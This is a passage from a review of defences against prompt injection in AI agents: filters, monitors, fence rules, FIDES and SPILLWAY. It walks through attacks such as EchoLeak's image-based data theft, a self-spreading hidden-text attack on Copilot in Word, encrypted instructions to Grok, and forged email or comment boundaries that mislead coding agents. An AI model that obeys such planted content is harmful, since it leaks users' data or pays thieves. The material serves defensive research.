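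*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a filter that rewrites text cannot combine three properties: giving similar texts similar rewrites, leaving safe texts unchanged, and making every output safe. If a filter has the first two properties, it leaves safe texts unchanged however close they are to the limit of what counts as safe, so it must also leave unchanged a text exactly on that limit. The proof excludes blocklists and classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, because blocking a document is an abrupt change, so it has little bearing on a filter like PIGuard.

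### PlanTERS: comparison with an agent that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) presents another approach, a theory called PlanTERS, which covers agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. A separate program, the monitor, then allows or denies each tool call. The theory's main theorem does not require anyone to recognise an instruction.

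Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks the difference between two secrets, the reference agent can leak that difference too.

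In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has looked up her account number, and the email contains an instruction to open a web address with that number in it. The agent obeys, which makes it insecure, because the attacker learns something that the reference agent would not have revealed, since it never opens web pages during this task. In another example, Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and an injected instruction makes it send the calendar to the attacker. This is acceptable under the theory because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. It is not acceptable if the instruction also makes the agent send a password reset code.

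The fence theorem shows how to make such agents secure with a fence, a rule in the monitor that permanently withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. If the fence covers every tool that an injection can call, the agent is relatively secure for every plan, whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The proof compares the real agent with a reference agent step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and the attacker sees nothing, while the reference agent waits. Then both take the next step of the plan. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the whole theory of about 31,600 lines.

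The theorem holds only if each injection causes at most one call, and if the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the user's secrets or the monitor's answers. It assumes the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but doesn't cover what their timing or number might reveal. The monitor can also block useful work, since an agent that loses its email tool on reading a message can't answer it. A monitor that denied every call would satisfy the definition, so Dongol advises checking separately that the agent can still do its work.

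Dongol also proves what a sanitiser would have to achieve. Let *v* be a piece of untrusted content and σ(*v*) the sanitised version. The function *parse* returns the instruction that the model finds in a text, or ⊥ if it finds none. The condition is:

*parse(σ(v)) = ⊥ for every v*

If this condition holds, the real agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent, and every plan is relatively secure with any monitor. But the condition depends on the model as much as the sanitiser, because no sanitiser can help a model that treats all text as instructions. In Dongol's words, a sanitiser "moves this assumption rather than removing it". A developer could meet the condition by passing on only values of a fixed type, such as a date or an amount. Training a model to ignore instructions in data might also meet it, but there would be no proof that it did. The condition must hold "for every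 *v*", and the measured error rates of filters that read free text are not close to meeting that requirement.

The theory is of little help with the invoices. It does not cover injections that make the agent act without revealing a secret, for example by paying a thief. It also does not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as the simple agents in most of these tests do. Blocking the payment tool once the agent has read an invoice would stop the thief, but an agent that must read the invoice before paying could no longer pay the supplier either.

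### When the agent needs an instruction it finds

Removing every instruction makes sense only if the agent never needs one. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested command-line agents on tasks where they do need an instruction found while working. They took 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, deleted something essential from each user's request, and put it back as a cue where the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a program. They also added a distractor beside the cue, an unrelated request that the agent should ignore. In one task, the user wants lost database records recovered. The cue describes which file is damaged and what to repair, and the distractor is a request to save the operating system version to a file.

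The benchmark multiplies two rates:

*task alignment = cue utilisation × distraction resistance*

Cue utilisation is the share of tasks the agent completes after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could complete when given the full request. Distraction resistance is the share of distractors it sees and does not carry out. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on cue utilisation and 27% on distraction resistance, for an alignment score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower on cue utilisation, at 77%, but resisted 94% of distractors, for an alignment score of 72%. So at least one model can tell cues from distractors fairly well without a filter.

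The filters mostly could not tell cues from distractors. Mavali and colleagues tried six defences on three weaker agents. All six reduced the number of distractors carried out, but the number of completed tasks usually fell too. With GPT-5.4 mini, SIC, which rewrites text until no instruction remains, cut the rate of executed distractors from 65% to 3% and the rate of completed tasks from 36% to 1%, because it removed the cues along with the distractors. With the same agent, Task Shield, which has a model judge whether each instruction serves the user's goal, cut executed distractors to 7%, and the agent still completed 33% of tasks. Task Shield did not have this advantage with the other two agents.

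These tasks are harder on filters than everyday work, because each one depends on a cue, so a filter that removes all instructions is bound to fail. The distractors were also harmless, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions might reasonably have let them through. One result is still directly relevant to attackers: without any filter, the agent MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, but only 50% of those written to fit it. Agents were also 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to carry out a distractor when a useful cue was placed next to it.

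Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a similar test, *AgentDyn*, with real attacks. They argue that AgentDojo overstates how well filters work because its files and emails rarely contain helpful instructions, and because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require this, and each also requires the agent to follow at least one harmless instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 cases. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

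| Filter | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

Protect AI's detector stopped almost every attack because it prevented the agent from doing almost any work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5, the agent finished one task in 60. PIGuard did little better. Three of AgentDyn's developers had also developed PIGuard, so they had no obvious motive to understate its performance. Prompt Guard 2 didn't interfere with normal work, and its apparent gain over no filter was only four tasks. Under attack, however, it discarded the whole tool result whenever it detected an injection, so the agent lost information it needed, and more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

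Part of this damage comes from blocking entire documents. DataFilter and CAD remove only passages, and in AgentDyn tests by CAD's developers, the agent could still do most of its usual work with either filter. CAD also sharply reduced the success of adaptive attacks, so a filter can sometimes remove a harmful instruction and keep a helpful one. However, the agent completed about a fifth fewer tasks than usual with CAD.

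Li and colleagues also point out that a sentence may deserve trust on a shop's checkout page but not in a customer's review. An agent therefore needs to know where a sentence came from, but attackers can also forge its apparent source.

### Attacks made of false data

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks that give the agent no instructions. An email tool labels the sender and body of each message it returns. The email service supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. In an agent data injection, the attacker writes a body that looks like the end of one message and the start of another, apparently from a colleague of the user. An ordinary program would parse this as one email, but the language model may process it as two and treat the forged address on the second as genuine.

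A website would prevent this kind of trick by escaping the attacker's quotation marks, which means marking them as plain text. That works because the program reading the data follows exact rules, but language models often ignored the marking. Against GPT-5.2, forged records with escaped quotation marks succeeded in 41.8% of cases, and records with dollar signs instead of quotation marks succeeded in 38.8%.

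Choi and colleagues also attacked real products. In one attack, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. A stranger has posted a comment there that contains what looks like a second comment, by the maintainer, with a command to run. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. They asked the developer for approval before running the command, but when explaining it they repeated the false claim that the maintainer had suggested it.

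In an adapted version of AgentDojo, data injections succeeded far more often than ordinary injected instructions. An agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defence obeyed 0.2% of 935 standard injected instructions but was misled by 49.1% of 108 data injections. With the Prompt Guard 2 filter, it was misled by 50.0% of the data injections. The filter flagged 326 of the injected instructions but none of the data injections, which contained nothing it had learned to recognise.

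Sanitising can stop these attacks if it removes the characters that make the forgery possible. Choi and colleagues stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from every field an outsider could write to, then asked models simple questions about the data. The table gives results before and after this step for three of the six models. "JSON" is a common format for structured data, and "correct" is the share of questions answered correctly with no attack.

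| Model | JSON: attack success | JSON: correct | Web pages: attack success | Web pages: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% → 3.0% | 84.8% → 67.9% | 100.0% → 8.3% | 97.8% → 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% → 0.0% | 81.2% → 71.4% | 33.3% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% → 3.0% | 83.9% → 72.3% | 93.3% → 18.3% | 97.8% → 80.6% |

The models lost between 10 and 30 percentage points of accuracy, because legitimate web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. Choi and colleagues consider the method impractical for that reason. Adding a random code that outsiders cannot guess to each genuine label reduced performance much less. In the agent test, it lowered attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%, and utility only from 86.5% to 83.3%. The code failed to protect the agent when it processed a whole list, for instance by adding up all transactions, and included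 the forged entry without checking its label. CaMeL is a system that tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts its use. Only its strictest version stopped every attack, and with that version the agent could complete 36.5% of its tasks.

#### Why invoice C leaves nothing to remove

Version C of the invoice, with its visible notice of new bank details, is simpler than any of these attacks. It contains no order and doesn't imitate a trusted label, so stripping brackets or adding random codes would have no effect. The false account number appears where an account number belongs, in a document the user told the agent to rely on. *PIPES* (2026), a paper on securing what agents read, cites earlier work by Schlichtkrull in which misleading content without commands subverted research agents in much the same way.

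An honest supplier may send the same sentence as a fraudster, and the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. A filter that reads only the document and removes 90% of the fraudulent notices therefore also removes 90% of the honest ones. Its detection rate always equals its false-positive rate, and more computing power would not help. This limit doesn't depend on the slow puzzle and specially built model that the proof by Ball and colleagues needs.

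Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a general argument of this kind using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. An attacker can misrepresent the setting so that a forbidden flow looks proper, and a defender who tightens the norms in response will block proper flows. The argument is persuasive when the defender cannot independently check the setting, but a company can do so if it has its own list of suppliers' accounts.

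### Separating well enough for one job

A defender of filters can reply that a filter doesn't need to separate instructions from data completely. An accounts department needs one that works on invoices, and the proofs about all programs, all models or all texts do not rule that out. For a single job, it may even be possible to define what the filter should remove. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that stay close to the user's task, uses a suitable rule, under which untrusted content may guide the task but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it. For example, a request to pay within 30 days is guidance, while an order to email the customer list to a stranger is a departure.

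The reply holds up best when the task is narrow enough for its input to fit into a form. Glukhov and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a system accepts only inputs from a pre-approved list, and warn that this makes the model less useful. Dongol suggests a milder version, passing only values of a fixed type, which resembles the content validation in the official guidance on files. The form has to be strict, though, because a free-text field for the supplier's name or the payment reference could hold an instruction.

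For jobs that need free text, the evidence is less favourable. Task Shield worked with one agent out of three, and CAD kept most of AgentDyn's tasks possible but still let some attacks through. These results suggest that a filter with access to the user's request can do better than one that looks for commands. But once the user leaves details to the document, it becomes harder to tell instructions that serve the request from those that depart from it. In AutoDojo's tests, attacks succeeded more often the more the user left open. In 11 of the 13 AgentDojo tasks that PISanitizer harmed, it had removed a harmless instruction the agent needed. Training the model instead of adding a filter does not avoid the problem. *SecOPD* assumes that the system receives a clear signal about which parts of its input to trust, and states that it cannot secure agents that have to work this out from context.

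Version C defeats even the strict form, and paying the thief's account is consistent with a request to pay the invoice. The company can instead take the account number from its own records, so the notice no longer affects the payment. A supplier that really has changed banks will then have to wait for payment until someone confirms the change by phone.

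## Filters in deployed systems and alongside limits on action

Taking account numbers from a company's own records limits which accounts an agent can pay, even if a filter misses a malicious instruction. Some developers of AI agents now combine filters with limits of this kind, partly because of attacks on their products.

### Attacks on commercial assistants

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails, chats and files. The security team Aim Labs found it in January 2025. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential data, follow the instructions in the email and put the data into the address of an image. The employee's software then loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything.

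Copilot had a classifier for injected instructions, but it missed this email, which Aim Labs had worded as advice to the employee and which did not mention an AI. Copilot also limited what data its output could send outside. It removed links to outside addresses but missed some written in a less common notation, and its list of permitted sites included Microsoft services that could fetch the attacker's address. The case is therefore evidence against incomplete output limits as much as against the classifier.

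In *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, published on Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger describes another, later flaw of this kind in Copilot. He argues that the outgoing channel is the only part of such a system where a developer can realistically enforce a rule.

In July 2026, Håkon Måløy disclosed an attack on Copilot in Word that spreads from one document to the next. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a compromised website and gives it to Copilot as a source for a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change figures in the report and copy the instructions into it. When a colleague uses that report as a source, Copilot does the same to the colleague's document.

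The hidden text is white and eight points high, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Word drops the colour and size before it passes the text to the model, which has the same effect as converting a PDF to plain text. The attack spreads only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot while an affected file is among the sources. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) notes that Måløy's report contains no evidence of attacks on real organisations.

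Microsoft tried two fixes. In April, it introduced a new editing feature that stopped the attack as originally worded, but the attack worked again with a different malicious task on the same day Måløy confirmed this. In July, Microsoft replaced the underlying model with GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the attack with the newer GPT-5.6. The attack still worked at publication with all of Microsoft's current protections in place. Because the protections were tested together, this result does not show how well any filter works on its own.

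Måløy advises customers to review documents before giving them to Copilot. A program that compares the extracted text with the visible page would be better suited to finding white text.

Another attack hides its instructions with encryption. In Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), a user asks xAI's assistant Grok to summarise a web page. The page contains an encrypted text, the key and a request to decrypt it. Grok can run code, so it decrypts the text. It then follows the instructions inside to put the user's name, approximate location and chat history into a web address and open that address. The security company Adversa AI reported the flaw in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

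A filter that classifies text without running code cannot read the encrypted part. But the attack does not rely on the kind of cryptographic limit that Ball and colleagues proved, because the key is on the page and a filter that ran the same code could also read the instructions. The request to decrypt is in plain text, so a filter that removes every instruction to an AI could detect it. Adversa AI leaves open whether a simpler encoding would also have got past the checks. The company sells a product that monitors agents' actions, so it has an interest in showing that checks on incoming text are insufficient.

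The same method worked on Google's Gemini, but there the user typed in the encrypted text to obtain content that Gemini normally refuses to produce. Because no third party planted the text, the Gemini case is weak evidence about filters on documents. The method's success rate on Gemini had fallen sharply by August, and Adversa AI could not tell whether new filters or new models were responsible.

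### Phishing emails aimed at assistants

Researchers staged all of these attacks, but criminals have begun to plant instructions too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the security company Barracuda of phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Some attackers evidently consider the method worth trying, but the discovery doesn't show how often assistants obeyed the instructions or how many such emails filters stopped.

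A filter for hidden text may flag many messages that contain no prompt injection. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe how phishers used invisible Unicode characters, known for hiding instructions to AI models, to break up words in ordinary phishing emails. A keyword filter that looks for "funding", for example, misses the word if invisible characters split it. Microsoft's search for these characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026).

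Anyone who counted each match as an attack on an AI would have reported a sixtyfold increase overnight. Deleting the characters would still have helped the email filter by restoring the words.

### What incidents can't measure

Incident reports leave out failed attacks. A filter that stopped 99 attempts and missed one would lead to the same report as a filter that missed the only attempt it faced. Researchers also choose which products to attack and usually publish their successes. These reports can therefore prove that a particular weakness existed, but not how often a filter stops attacks.

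A company's own logs are only slightly better, because they record what the filter flagged, including false alarms, but not what it missed. Without the filter, the agent might have ignored even the injections that were correctly flagged. To find out, a company could give flagged documents to a copy of its agent with simulated tools and count how often it obeys the injected instructions. The company would also have to check a sample of the documents that passed for missed injections.

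### Developers' own assessments

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) stated that defending against manipulative content "cannot rely only on filtering inputs". The company reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people. One 2025 attack was an email that looked like routine follow-up on a company restructuring. It claimed the reader's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails on that subject.

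OpenAI says that filters between the agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks like this one, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer also caps the refunds.

In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail before this check because the trained model refuses, but it doesn't report how often the model or Safe Url stops an attack.

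*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, in which adaptive attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The rate rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts had been independent. To measure what a filter contributes, a developer would have to repeat such attacks on the same model with the filter on and off.

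### FIDES: labels instead of judgments about text

Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) limits actions without trying to recognise an injection. The company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental version in its toolkit for building agents. Each piece of content has one label for whether it is trusted and another for how confidential it is. When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the most restrictive labels among them. Before a tool runs, ordinary program code compares the labels with the tool's rules.

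If a company sets its payment tool to reject untrusted content, FIDES blocks the payment or asks a person to approve it once the agent has read an invoice, much as the fence in Dongol's PlanTERS theory withdraws tools. It does this for an honest invoice as well as for the three malicious ones.

A filter doesn't change this, because a cleaned invoice still comes from outside and stays untrusted. But if the filter removes the white text in version B, the agent will probably ask the person to approve a payment to the supplier instead of the thief. This matters if the person approves dozens of requests a day without reading them closely.

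FIDES can also give the planner a reference to the invoice instead of its text. A second model, which has no tools, then reads the invoice and answers questions about it. Its answers remain untrusted because malicious text in the invoice may have altered them.

This only works if the labels are correct. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted, and one untrusted document makes everything after it untrusted. Strict rules also interfere with normal work. On AgentDojo, systems with deterministic policies have completed up to 30% fewer tasks.

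### SPILLWAY: a sanitiser combined with an action check

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines a filter with a check on where an action is going. A sanitiser edits what the agent reads, the check examines each tool call that has an effect, and a language model reconsiders some of the calls the check refused.

The check concerns targets, such as the recipient of an email or the account for a payment. Let *T* be the text of the user's request, *U* the text of all tool output so far and *X* the targets of the proposed call. SPILLWAY first finds the targets that came from tool output and not from the user:

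*new(X) = {x in X : some identifier in x appears in U but not in T}*

An identifier is an email address, a web address or a whole value such as an account number. SPILLWAY then looks up the new targets in an index, *I*. The index contains only values that a tool returned in a field reserved for identities, such as the sender of an email or the members of a chat channel, so text from the body of an email never enters it. The call passes if every new target is in *I* and none appears in free text.

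If the user asks for a reply to a supplier's email, the sender's address is in the index, so the check allows the reply. If the body of that email contains an instruction to forward files to another address, the check blocks the call, however the attacker words the instruction. Fixed rules allow some exceptions, for example when the user writes "Alice" and the address contains that name.

The sanitiser also uses fixed rules and no language model. It removes:

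- forged chat turns, which imitate the markers that separate a user's message from other text
- passages in the template that AgentDojo uses for its standard attack
- text that addresses the agent about its task or dictates a tool call
- claims that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account

The language model, called the judge, reviews only calls that the check has refused. To approve a call, it must find that the user's task implies this recipient and that the user requested this action and content. The judge is needed because people often leave details such as the recipient to a document, for example by asking the agent to send a report to the address in the meeting notes. If the instruction rules removed the text containing the target, SPILLWAY does not consult the judge and the call stays blocked.

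#### Results

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on all 949 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo with each of three agent models, GPT-4o mini and two open Qwen3 models. The table averages results over the models and the four environments for AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. Attack success counts only actions that reached a target the user had not named. Progent checks calls against permissions that a language model writes, DRIFT checks them against a plan, and ROPE checks where sensitive values came from.

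| Defence | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 54.0% | 41.7% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 6.0% | 33.2% | 23.0% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 43.7% | 37.1% |
| DRIFT | 1.6% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| ROPE | 0.5% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 0.0% | 53.9% | 48.9% |

SPILLWAY stopped every attack, even when the count included attack goals that involve no new target, and left clean utility almost unchanged. It needed few extra model calls, since the judge ran less than once every two tasks in the two environments where the paper reports its frequency.

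ROPE might have done better with a stronger model for its first step, which decides what sources a task may use, but it still did worse than SPILLWAY in a separate comparison where it used Claude Opus 4.8 for that step. On seven sets of tasks with GPT-4o mini, ROPE's average utility under attack was 46.8%, against 55.3% for SPILLWAY, and its attack success rate was 1.5%, against zero.

#### With parts switched off

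Lim and colleagues ran the smallest of the three agent models with different combinations of the parts to see what each one contributes. The table shows utility under attack and whether any attack reached its target.

| Parts in use | Bank | Slack | Travel | Workspace | Did any attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 41.9% | 22.9% | 43.4% | Yes, in all four |
| Check | about 33% | 18.1% | 24.3% | 44.5% | No |
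| Check and judge | about 37% | 19.0% | 24.3% | 43.9% | Yes, in the bank and workspace |
| Check and sanitiser | 37.5% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 41.2% | No |
| All three | 43.8% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 41.4% | No |

The check alone stopped every attack, so the sanitiser added no security in this test. Sanitising can still improve utility, because an agent that has read an injection may keep trying to carry it out and neglect the user's task, even if the check blocks every attempt. Removing the injection first raised utility by about ten percentage points in the Slack and travel environments but lowered it by three points in the workspace environment.

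The sanitiser became important for security once the judge could overrule the check. Without the sanitiser, the judge approved a payment to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. It also accepted an attacker's address as a meeting participant. Neither attack worked with the sanitiser in place.

Lim and colleagues did not run the sanitiser without the check, so they did not measure how many attacks it would stop by itself. When they let the judge see targets from removed text again, attack success stayed at zero because the agent no longer proposed any of those targets. This is indirect evidence that the sanitiser removed the standard attack thoroughly.

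#### A rule written for the benchmark

That result is unsurprising, because one of the sanitiser's rules matches the test's attack template. AgentDojo wraps each standard injection in the same labels and opening words, and SPILLWAY removes text with that wrapping, which a real attacker has no reason to use.

The rule probably inflates utility under attack, including SPILLWAY's lead over the other defences, because an injection in different wrapping might have stayed in the text and distracted the agent. It cannot have raised clean utility, which is measured without injections. It also had no effect on the run in which the check alone stopped every attack, because the sanitiser was off.

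The complete system's score of zero is also less certain than the check's. It depends on the sanitiser finding the injections that would otherwise mislead the judge, and the template rule makes this easy. The sanitiser's other rules might have caught many of the same injections. Lim and colleagues don't report a run with only the template rule switched off, which would show how much that rule contributes.

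#### Attacks in other wording

The researchers also replayed attacks from other projects. One used forged chat turns and succeeded against an undefended agent in 65% of Slack cases and 25% of workspace cases, but in none with SPILLWAY. The comparison with ROPE illustrates what a filter adds. ROPE blocked most of the harmful calls but left the injections in place, and the agent completed only about 16% of its tasks in each environment. With SPILLWAY, it completed 29% in Slack and 40% in the workspace. SPILLWAY has a rule for forged turns, so this attack again used a pattern its sanitiser was designed to recognise.

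Injections from AutoDojo, the search that learns from its successes, were a harder test, and 4 of 389 initially got through. No rule had matched their text, and the judge had decided that the user's request covered the attacker's target. Lim and colleagues then used these four cases to write new rules, including the one about changed accounts. After that, none of the 389 succeeded, but they acknowledge that the test was no longer independent.

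They therefore tried two more sets of 144 bank cases each. In one, attacks succeeded in 0.7% of cases, or 1.4% counting a payment that AgentDojo's scoring missed. In the other, no attacks succeeded, but half of that set's injection texts used AgentDojo's standard template.

PISmith, the trained attacker, succeeded in 57% of cases against an undefended agent and in less than 1% with SPILLWAY. Neither its injections nor AutoDojo's were written with SPILLWAY in mind, so all these results are for fixed attacks. Lim and colleagues expect an adaptive attacker to target the judge, the rules for exceptions and the word lists SPILLWAY uses to identify which tools and fields matter.

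An attacker can also write to an identity field by sending an email, which puts the attacker's address in the index. In a test of this weakness, no attack succeeded in 126 cases with the defence, but only one had succeeded without it. The defence blocked that attack because the injection repeated the address in its text. The test did not include an instruction that avoided the address, for instance by asking for a reply to "the sender".

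#### SPILLWAY and the invoices

When a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number normally comes from the document's text rather than an identity field. The check would therefore block a legitimate invoice as well as versions B and C, unless an exception applied, and the judge would have to decide. In version B, the sanitiser should remove the hidden instruction, after which the agent would probably propose the supplier's account.

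SPILLWAY is one of the few systems with a rule for version C, the visible notice of new bank details. The rule also removes notices from honest suppliers. This may be the right choice for a company, since someone should confirm any new account before sending money to it. The scores don't reflect the loss of honest notices because the rule matched nothing in AgentDojo's ordinary data, which evidently contains none in that form.

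A thief could avoid the rule by leaving out the notice and printing the wrong account number at the bottom of a plausible invoice. The judge would then decide whether to allow the payment, and it already approved one such payment when the sanitiser was off. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a payee named in a bill that the user asked the agent to pay.

### Limits on action need adaptive tests too

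In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that most of the evidence for limits on action came from tests against fixed attacks. Filters had also looked strong in such tests until adaptive attackers broke them. The abstract applies this criticism to every defence that limits action, which is too strong, because the paper later mentions adaptive tests by Progent's developers. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own tools of this kind.

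They also ran a small adaptive test of Progent. Ordinary code enforces its permissions, but a language model writes them and may widen them after reading tool results. The attack therefore described the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the test covered eight user tasks in each of three environments.

The standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, averaged over three runs. The adaptive attack succeeded in only 2.6%, but it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant to persuade the permission-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. Utility under attack fell from 45% to 27% with Progent. In the workspace, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so a third of the average doesn't measure Progent's effect.

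AutoDojo's search produced stronger attacks. In tests by Lim and colleagues, injections optimised against Progent succeeded in 10 to 12% of cases with Progent in place, depending on the environment, still well below the 33 to 57% without a defence. A limit on actions can be harder to beat than a classifier because the code can refuse a call even if the model has been fooled. This advantage shrinks when another model can change the permissions or overrule the refusal.

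Some attacks can also cause harm without any forbidden action. In the Word attack, the user asks Copilot to write a report, and the harm is a wrong figure in it. A check on recipients would not block the report when an employee later sends it to a colleague. Filters and checks for hidden text can still help in such cases, as can a person who compares the figures with their source.

Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest unsolved problem to be tasks in which an outsider's text must determine the action, such as paying an invoice. Systems such as CaMeL ask the user to approve the action, but the attacker may deceive the user too, and people who receive many approval requests tend to stop checking them.
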